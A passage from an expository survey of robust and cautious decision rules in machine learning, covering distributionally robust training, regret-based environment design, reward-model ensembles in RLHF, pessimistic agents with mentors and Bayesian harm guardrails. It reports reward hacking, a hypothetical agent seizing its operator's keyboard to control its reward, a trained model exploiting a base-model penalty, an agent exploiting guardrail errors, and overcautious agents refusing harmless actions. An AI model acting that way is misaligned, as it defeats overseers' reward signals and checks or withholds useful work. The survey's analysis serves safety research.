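With $\phi(t) = t\log t$, the left side is relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent used as a penalty. With $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$, it is the $\chi^2$ divergence. In the example, a relative-entropy ball of radius below about 0.06 excludes a one-seventh share for the small group, so robust training would still select the first model.

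The distributions in these balls only reweight examples that are already possible under $P$. A Wasserstein ball instead limits the average distance that probability must move to turn $P$ into another distribution, so it can include distributions with examples slightly unlike any in the data.

If developers know which groups matter, they can let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of those groups. Expected loss is linear in the mixture, so the worst mixture is always a single group. If they don't know the groups, they can guard against every subpopulation that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The highest expected loss among these subpopulations is the conditional value-at-risk that Löhr and colleagues used, here taken over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes that this conditional value-at-risk bounds the worst group's loss when $\alpha$ is close to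 the smallest group's share.

Searching through all those subpopulations would be hopeless, but a dual form replaces the search with a minimum over one number $t$. In the version that *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2020) uses, apart from the sign of $t$,

$$\max_{Q \le P/\alpha} E_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}E_P\big[(\ell - t)_+\big]\right\},$$

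where $(x)_+$ again replaces negative values with 0. The left side can't be larger, because $E_Q[\ell] \le t + E_Q[(\ell-t)_+]$ and no example's weight under $Q$ exceeds $1/\alpha$ times its weight under $P$. The two sides are equal when $t$ is the loss that only a fraction $\alpha$ of cases exceed. A training procedure can therefore adjust $t$ and $\theta$ together.

If all examples within a group have the same loss, the two models score 0.9 and 0.3 when $\alpha$ is 5%. When $\alpha$ is 50%, they score 0.18 and 0.21, so the first model again has the lower score. The ranking switches at 35%. A procedure that never focused on less than the worst half of the examples, CreDRO's default limit, would therefore still select the first model.

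### Group-robust training

A network can do perfectly on the worst group in its training data and still do badly on new examples from that group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed this on three datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds, most water birds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to identify hair colour, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions.

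The table gives accuracy on the worst group in new test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-robust, standard settings | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the robust objective made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group, leaving little to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the networks could no longer fit every example, and it mattered which groups they fitted badly. Average accuracy was one to four percentage points lower than with ordinary training at standard settings.

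These gains are large, but the developers had to know the misleading cue in advance and label every training example by group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes two later methods that relax the objective. One, from 2021, is for cases where the known groups don't capture every misleading cue. The other, quantile risk minimisation, from 2022, falls between the average and the worst case. For example, it can minimise the loss level that a model stays under in 90% of training environments. This ignores the most extreme environments, but it assumes that future environments will resemble a sample of the training ones.

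Other results have been less encouraging. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) examines why generalized reweighting does not improve on ordinary training (ERM). In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), researchers trained models to predict whether people earn over \$50,000, using data in which every level of education was equally common. They then tested the models on the real mix of education levels. Group-robust training improved on ordinary training but was still right for only 56% of people in the group where it did worst. The paper's own method, which also allows for shifts within each group, did better.

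### Why maximin chooses impossible environments

In reinforcement learning, developers can often generate new training environments, which researchers call levels. One way to make an agent robust is to train a second program, the adversary, to find the levels where the agent does worst, but the adversary can succeed by making a level impossible.

An agent might earn 0.2 in a maze where the best possible return is 1, and 0 in a maze where a wall blocks off the goal. A maximin adversary chooses the blocked maze, where the agent learns nothing because no action earns a reward. The agent's regret is 0 in that maze and 0.8 in the solvable one, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses the solvable maze.

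*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method called PAIRED. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents try to solve it. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train, and the other agent is used to estimate what is achievable. The adversary's reward is the other agent's return minus the protagonist's, so it gains nothing from a maze that neither can solve. It does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the other agent solves, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

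Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on unfamiliar mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Agents trained against a maximin adversary solved 10% of trials in the first maze and none in the second, and agents trained on random mazes solved none in either. In a separate test, the maximin adversary could apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limits on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

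Minimax regret also has problems as a training objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that calculating regret requires the best policy for each level, which developers usually don't have. Several policies can also share the smallest maximum regret but perform very differently in ordinary levels, and minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them.

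### When training leaves the goal open

Regret-based training was originally a way to produce more capable agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also prevents agents from learning the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner in training, an agent that goes to the corner will do nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese.

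A level is distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose a substantial part of the true return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner instead of looking for the cheese loses at most 0.001 on average. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and a procedure that stops within 0.01 of the best average could easily return this policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere in deployment, the mouse will fail most of the time.

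Training that gets within 0.01 of the smallest possible maximum regret can't return such a policy. An agent that sees the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that has regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore under every mixture of levels. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of each level.

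Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in deployment, where a mouse with the wrong goal keeps collecting keys it can't use.

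The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to 10%, and also tried training only on distinguishing levels. The ordinary method, domain randomisation, samples levels from this fixed mix. They compared it with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores levels in which the agent has high regret and trains it on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. Each regret-based method either calculated the best possible return exactly or estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

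Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Agents that learned the wrong goal kept their skills, since they still did well in ordinary levels and pursued that goal competently in distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels. Those trained using ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

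Training longer with domain randomisation didn't make it match the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, it still did worse at low shares after 1.5 billion steps than most of those methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run because they also have to evaluate candidate levels.

The regret-based methods failed in several cases. When training included no distinguishing levels, agents learned the wrong goal unless ACCEL's edits could create such levels. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. If the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, the estimate is based on a maximum of one, so the estimated regret is almost zero and the adversary doesn't select the levels it should. Even some successful agents had blind spots, which were cheese positions that the mouse did not go to.

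Maximin training did much worse. In Cheese in the Corner, it filled about 80% of the adversary's store with unsolvable levels under most training mixes, while only about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random were unsolvable. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the wrong goal in advance, but the worlds are small grids and the developers can generate any level they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to make better adversaries. It seems plausible that such systems would be better at finding revealing situations, but the guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in those situations. If the reward is higher for going to the corner, regret-based training will teach the mouse to go there.

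### Training against several reward models

Language-model developers rarely have a reward they can trust everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can amplify errors even when the reward model is accurate on average, because training pushes the language model toward answers the reward model overrates. For example, if 1,000 answers are all worth 5 and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 8.2.

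One response is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. Developers can use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Here $p$ is a distribution over the reward $r$ for a given answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. This is Hansen and Sargent's formula with rewards as payoffs and $\beta$ in place of $\theta$, so it approaches the average reward when $\beta$ is large and the lowest reward when $\beta$ is small. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

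| Scores from three reward models | Average | β = 10 | β = 5 | β = 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 and 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 5, 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The language model learns to prefer the disputed answer when $\beta$ is 5 or more and the undisputed one when $\beta$ is 2. But if all three reward models give a worthless answer a score of 8, every version of the rule also gives it 8.

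Shared errors are a serious weakness of groups of reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that these groups reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and that their members may all make the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that different random seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors. It describes a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to actual error, partly because they all started from the same language model.

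Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy (the reward available for training), rather than relying on a handful of trained models. The correlation is measured over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The new policy has to do well under the worst of these rewards.

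Write $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set, rescaled the same way, has the form

$$R = r\tilde{R} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde{R}$ and also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An imaginary opponent chooses $Z$, and does the most damage by making it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. The worst-case reward of policy $\pi$ is therefore

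$$r\,E_\pi[\tilde{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E_\pi[\tilde{R}]^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in what they visit and do. The reference policy scores 0. With $r$ at 0.4, a policy that raises the proxy to 2 scores about 0.34 if $\chi^2$ is 4.25, but about −1.03 if it is 8. The second policy has the same proxy reward, but it departs further from familiar behaviour and could be worse than the reference.

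Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a small tomato-watering game and RLHF. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In RLHF, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward. The method had competitive true rewards and better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. A group of reward models, tested only in RLHF, raised the true reward only slightly above the reference policy's.

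The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its main measure is the quantity the method maximises. It also leaves out runs that entered situations the reference policy never visited, where the worst case has no lower limit. The guarantee depends on $r$, which developers can't measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

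Too much caution also harms training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give the current policy low scores, so that the policy can't benefit from overrated answers. It warns that an overly pessimistic reward model also underrates good policies, which leads training to discard them.

### Preparing for other people's preferences

A reward model can also fit the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons but not those of the people who later use the system. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preferences may drift over time as well.

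*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies robust training to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. One of its two versions uses a Wasserstein ball, approximated by penalising the model when small changes in an example would change the loss a lot. The other uses a relative-entropy ball and weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss. If $\tau$ is 0.005, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher gets about seven times the weight. This weighting helps if high-loss examples represent neglected users, but it could do harm if they are mislabelled.

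In a small experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear and tested them as the preference moved towards anger. Ordinary training did best near the original mix and got much worse as the preference changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained models on pairs of qualities such as truthfulness and complexity, and the robust versions did better on all five measures tested, including three that were absent from training.

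They also compared models on standard benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the relative-entropy version, with $\tau$ at 0.005, scored 0.72 for following instructions and 0.24 for mathematics, compared with 0.62 and 0.03 after ordinary training. Its score for multistep reasoning was lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.44. It is hard to tell how much these differences reflect robustness to new preferences, since the benchmarks measure ability. The comparison also doesn't include the model's scores before either kind of training, so ordinary training may just have damaged its mathematics more.

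The robust versions also have weaker guarantees about how fast they learn. With $n$ examples, the proven bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for robust training and $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary training, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) has since applied divergence balls to short spans of text within an answer and tested the method on mathematics and coding under distribution shift.

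### Shifts that the set handles badly

Robust training can do worse than ordinary training even when conditions change in the direction it guards against. In the example with two groups, suppose the small group's share doubles from 5% to 10%. The first model's average loss is then 0.18 and the second's is 0.21. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) makes the general point that the worst-case objective doesn't by itself guarantee better results on shifts less severe than the worst case. In its experiments, robust training gave lower losses on difficult subpopulations but somewhat worse average performance.

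The set may also leave out the change that occurs. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises relative-entropy and $\chi^2$ balls for excluding too many relevant distributions, and found that Wasserstein balls gave more realistic worst cases in its tests. But Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad set can prepare a model for implausible conditions and leave it less prepared for likely ones.

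Liu and colleagues directly tested a set of possible rewards that was too narrow. In one version of their method, they assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and acceleration in the traffic task. This made the worst case less extreme and easier to interpret, and the resulting policies did best under the worst reward of that form. When they scored the policies on features that the set had left out, this version's performance declined, while the version with no assumption about the reward's form lost very little.

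## Whether cautious rules prevent overconfident failures, and at what cost

Robust training ends before a system goes into use. A system that keeps learning afterwards can discover conditions its developers didn't foresee, but its experiments may do harm. The regret theorems for partial hypotheses allow some bad experiments because later rounds make up for them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. If a mistake could be irreparable, trial and error isn't safe, and the system needs another source of information, such as a supervisor it can ask.

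### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that starts with a list of world models. Each model predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will get, after any sequence of actions. The agent updates its credence in each model by Bayes' rule.

At each step, the agent ranks the models by credence and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. Suppose five models have credences of 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%. With $\beta$ at 95%, the agent keeps the top three, which add up to 96%. It then picks the policy that solves

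$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi},$$

where $M_\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less. This is maximin expected utility over a set that the agent rebuilds after every observation.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor that can choose actions on its behalf. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its credences, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct. It asks if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, an agent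 whose worst-case value is 0.3 and who calculates 0.9 for the mentor will ask 30% of the time. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

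Their safety guarantee is about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, perhaps the deletion of a company's last backup. Alongside the true model $\mu$, the agent's list contains a model $\mu_E$ that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can separate the two models while $E$ hasn't happened, so the ratio of their credences stays the same. If the agent's credence in $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, then $\mu_E$ must be in the set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the agent's initial credence in $\mu_E$, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

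$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The designers only need to include enough models that $E$ is a disaster under at least one of them. They don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. This protection is much stronger than a list of forbidden actions, and it doesn't depend on the mentor noticing that the agent is about to do something dangerous.

But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If its initial credence in $\mu_E$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be at least 99.999999% to keep the bound down to 1%. With $\beta$ at 99%, the bound gives no guarantee about this event. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period with the mentor in charge would raise the agent's credence in the true model. That helps, but it can't change the ratio of the agent's credences in $\mu$ and $\mu_E$, because the two models make the same predictions throughout that period.

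The guarantee also applies to new events that would be good. For every harmless new event, the list contains a model in which that event ends all reward. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a disaster that no one has described will therefore also avoid equally simple improvements, unless the mentor introduces them.

All of this assumes that the agent's list of models includes the true one. The assumption is mild if the list contains every computable model, but then nobody can carry out the calculations. A practical agent would need a much shorter list, which brings back the realizability problem: the list may omit the true model, and with it the model that would have made the agent cautious about $E$. The performance results hold only in the long run, so they don't limit how often the agent might ask for help before its requests become rare.

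Cohen and Hutter give an informal argument, which they say needs more rigour, that pessimism could help with a flawed reward. Suppose an operator rates the agent by typing a number. The agent's experience fits both a model in which reward is the operator's satisfaction and one in which reward is whatever number someone enters. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models leaves the keyboard alone, because it expects little reward from seizing it under the satisfaction model.

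Averaging over the same kind of uncertainty can make a system less safe. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that this penalty can fail if the base model is a good Bayesian imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator can't rule out that people would do something extreme, so it gives extreme behaviour some probability, which keeps the penalty for that behaviour small. They prove a bound on the penalty that depends on how simple the unfamiliar situation and the goal are to describe, not on how much data the imitator has seen.

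They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Like the pessimistic agent, it is intractable, and they could not test it.

### A guardrail against plausible harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions proposed by another system. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It keeps a theory if the theory's credence is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example with five models, an $\alpha$ of 5% again keeps the top three,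 because the third has 6/96 of the total, or 6.3%, while the fourth has 3/99, or 3.0%.

The guardrail rejects an action if any theory it keeps gives a probability of harm above some limit $C$. Suppose those three theories give probabilities of 1%, 2% and 30%, and the other two each give 1%. The average, weighted by credence, is about 2.9%. With a limit of 10%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, but this one rejects it.

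Write $T_\alpha$ for the theories the guardrail keeps, $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ for its initial credence. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

for every proposed action $x$ at every time. The proof uses the fact that the credence in the true theory is unlikely ever to fall below a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value. The observations needn't be independent or come from an unchanging source, but the true theory must be on the list.

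Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an "exploding bandit", a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its "yes" features that count. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which features count. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit close to the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are the most likely to make it explode. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

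Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, though it was sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

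The cautious guardrail had no clear advantage over averaging in this test. The test suits averaging well because the experiment drew the true theory from the agent's starting distribution. The test doesn't show how the two would compare if the starting credences were badly wrong.

The guarantee is demanding. The true theory starts with a credence of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. At 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guardrail's estimates matched or exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but at high values of $\alpha$ they usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

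A limit on the risk of each action also does little to limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many episodes end in an explosion when $C$ was 10%, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk to 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per action.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems. Even with unlimited data, some simple theories that fit every observation may still predict harm from harmless actions. The system proposing actions might also learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates. Another open problem is that the approach needs a theory that describes the whole world correctly. They suggest working with partial explanations instead, which is close to the idea behind infra-Bayesian hypotheses.

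Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, include a guardrail in a design called Scientist AI. The design centres on a Predictor that estimates probabilities and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with staying silent, and withholds it if the increase is too large. Because the Predictor approximates a single Bayesian posterior, the guardrail averages over hypotheses instead of using the plausible hypothesis that predicts the most harm, though it can add a margin for errors in the approximation.

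The main theorem of this later work addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data, and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. An overconfident but honest Predictor could therefore still approve a harmful action. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding independent verification and operational controls to the guardrail, which seems sensible for this reason.

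### The interval bandit and Newcomb's problem

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Manish Aryal and colleagues compared cautious infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary Bayesian ones. They first checked that an infra-Bayesian agent with no ambiguity makes the same choices as a Bayesian one, then gave the agents three kinds of problem.

In the interval bandit, the agent chooses between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 1 gives the reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly an adversary, picks both probabilities afresh in each round, so past results don't help the agent predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain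 of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of those combinations favour arm 1.

An agent that always plays arm 1 can fall short of the best choice by 0.5 per round, when the arms' probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent plays arm 2, and its largest shortfall is 0.3, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all allowed combinations equally likely would also play arm 2, since the arms' average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The test shows that an arbitrary prior can lead to a bad choice, but a uniform prior avoids it here.

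The infra-Bayesian agent maximises its worst-case reward, which is a different aim from minimising worst-case regret, and it doesn't have the smallest possible worst-case regret. An agent that played arm 1 at random 37.5% of the time would have an expected shortfall of at most about 0.19 per round, provided the process picked the probabilities before the agent's random draw.

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor instead of an unknown probability. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box contains \$1, and an opaque box contains \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. The agent can take one box or both. If it takes only the opaque box with probability $q$ and the predictor's accuracy is $a$, its expected payoff is

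$$10\big[q(2a-1) + (1-a)\big] + (1-q).$$

This rises with $q$ if $a$ is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, for instance, taking one box yields \$9 on average and taking both yields \$2. The infra-Bayesian agent took one box when accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is optimal. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes at any accuracy, because its choice can't change what is already in them.

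We can learn little about caution from this result, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and had no range of probabilities to guard against. It did well because it compared whole policies and allowed the prediction to depend on the policy. A precise Bayesian agent that did the same would also take one box. Aryal and colleagues note that evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, though they think it does so for the wrong reason.

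### The trap bandit

The trap bandit is the most informative of the three tests because it includes a danger, and avoiding that danger means giving up some reward. One arm yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a safe world, that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes yields −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is risky as ambiguous but has ordinary credences about which arm is which. The greedy Bayesian agent has credences about both questions and always picks the arm with the higher expected reward in the next round.

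| Risky worlds | Agent | Credence that the world is risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | Ambiguous | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | Ambiguous | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

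If nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian who expects nearly all worlds to be safe, but exactly as well as a Bayesian with accurate credences. Replacing greedy choice with Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its credences, barely helps the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret is still 595.2.

The regret figures reveal how dangerous the trap was. In a safe world, playing the worse arm costs 0.4 per round, so a regret of 40 corresponds to 100 rounds. In a risky world, the highest figure, 960, is then 9.6 per round. If $c$ is the probability of a catastrophe each time the agent plays the trapped arm, the loss from playing it instead of the other arm is

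$$0.3 - (0.7 - 1000c) = 1000c - 0.4.$$

Setting this equal to 9.6 gives $c = 0.01$. An agent that played the trapped arm 100 times would then have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the 65% in the table.

Now suppose the agent has learned which arm pays better and has a credence of $r$ that the world is risky. The better-paying arm has an expected reward of $0.7 - 10r$, so a greedy Bayesian avoids it if

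$$0.7 - 10r < 0.3, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r > 0.04.$$

A credence in risk of just over 4% is therefore enough to avoid the trap at that point. The misinformed Bayesian's credence was 1%, when the true figure was 99%. A less extreme estimate would have avoided most of its losses, even if it was still inaccurate.

The infra-Bayesian agent still has an advantage if its designers have no idea how common risky worlds are. They can leave that probability unspecified, and the agent will avoid the trap once it learns which arm is dangerous. But they must include the risky world among its hypotheses. If they had left it out for both agents, both would have favoured the trapped arm. The experiment supports caution about the probability of a known danger, but it doesn't test dangers missing from the agents' hypotheses.

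In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. It played the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, and would still have avoided the better arm if only one world in a million had been risky.

### Refusing to explore

A longer game shows more clearly how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious. Suppose the trap bandit lasts 10,000 rounds, and the agent knows which arm gives the higher reward and has 10% credence that the world is risky. It could play that arm until the first catastrophe, if any, and then switch for good. In a safe world, this earns 4,000 more than always playing the other arm. In a risky world, the first catastrophe takes 100 rounds on average, so the plan earns about 960 less. The expected gain is $0.9 \times 4000 - 0.1 \times 960$, or about 3,500.

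A Bayesian agent that plans ahead would accept this gamble. An agent that maximises its worst-case expected utility over both worlds refuses, however long the game lasts, because exploring always does worse than the alternative in the risky world. The greedy Bayesian also refuses, but only because it considers one round at a time. Minimax regret, restricted to these two plans, favours exploring, because the largest regret is 960 for exploring and 4,000 for never trying the better arm. In a game of only 100 rounds, it favours refusing, because the largest regret is about 609 for exploring and 40 for avoiding the arm.

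Minimax regret gives the more sensible answer here only if the agent can make up for a loss of 1,000 later. So designers have to decide which losses are irreparable before choosing how much exploration to allow.

Cohen and Hutter's agent reduces this problem by letting the mentor explore, so it can learn from actions it would have been too cautious to choose. But the mentor has to be willing and able to take those actions safely, so the agent may never learn about options the mentor also avoids. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 study by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their agent is less extreme because it ignores models with too little credence, but it ignores fewer models as $\beta$ approaches 1.

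### When no option is safe

Stopping is harmless in the exploding bandit, where an agent with no permitted actions earns no further reward. In the simulated driving task, the detour was safe because the agent had plenty of data about it. Many real systems have no safe option like these. A system that controls a power station or monitors a patient can do serious harm by waiting.

Suppose an AI system is considering a repair and has two plausible theories. According to the first, the probability of harm is 15% if it makes the repair and 1% if it waits. According to the second, the probabilities are 2% and 40%. A guardrail with a 10% limit rejects the repair because of the first theory. If the system then waits by default, without the guardrail checking that option, the probability of harm could be as high as 40%.

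The worst-case rule favours the repair if designers apply it to waiting as well, since the worst case is 15% for the repair and 40% for waiting. A permissive rule allows either choice, because each theory favours a different one. If both theories are equally likely, the averages are 8.5% for the repair and 20.5% for waiting, so a precise Bayesian also chooses the repair. Caution leads to the worse choice only when the designers examine the risks of acting and assume that waiting has none.

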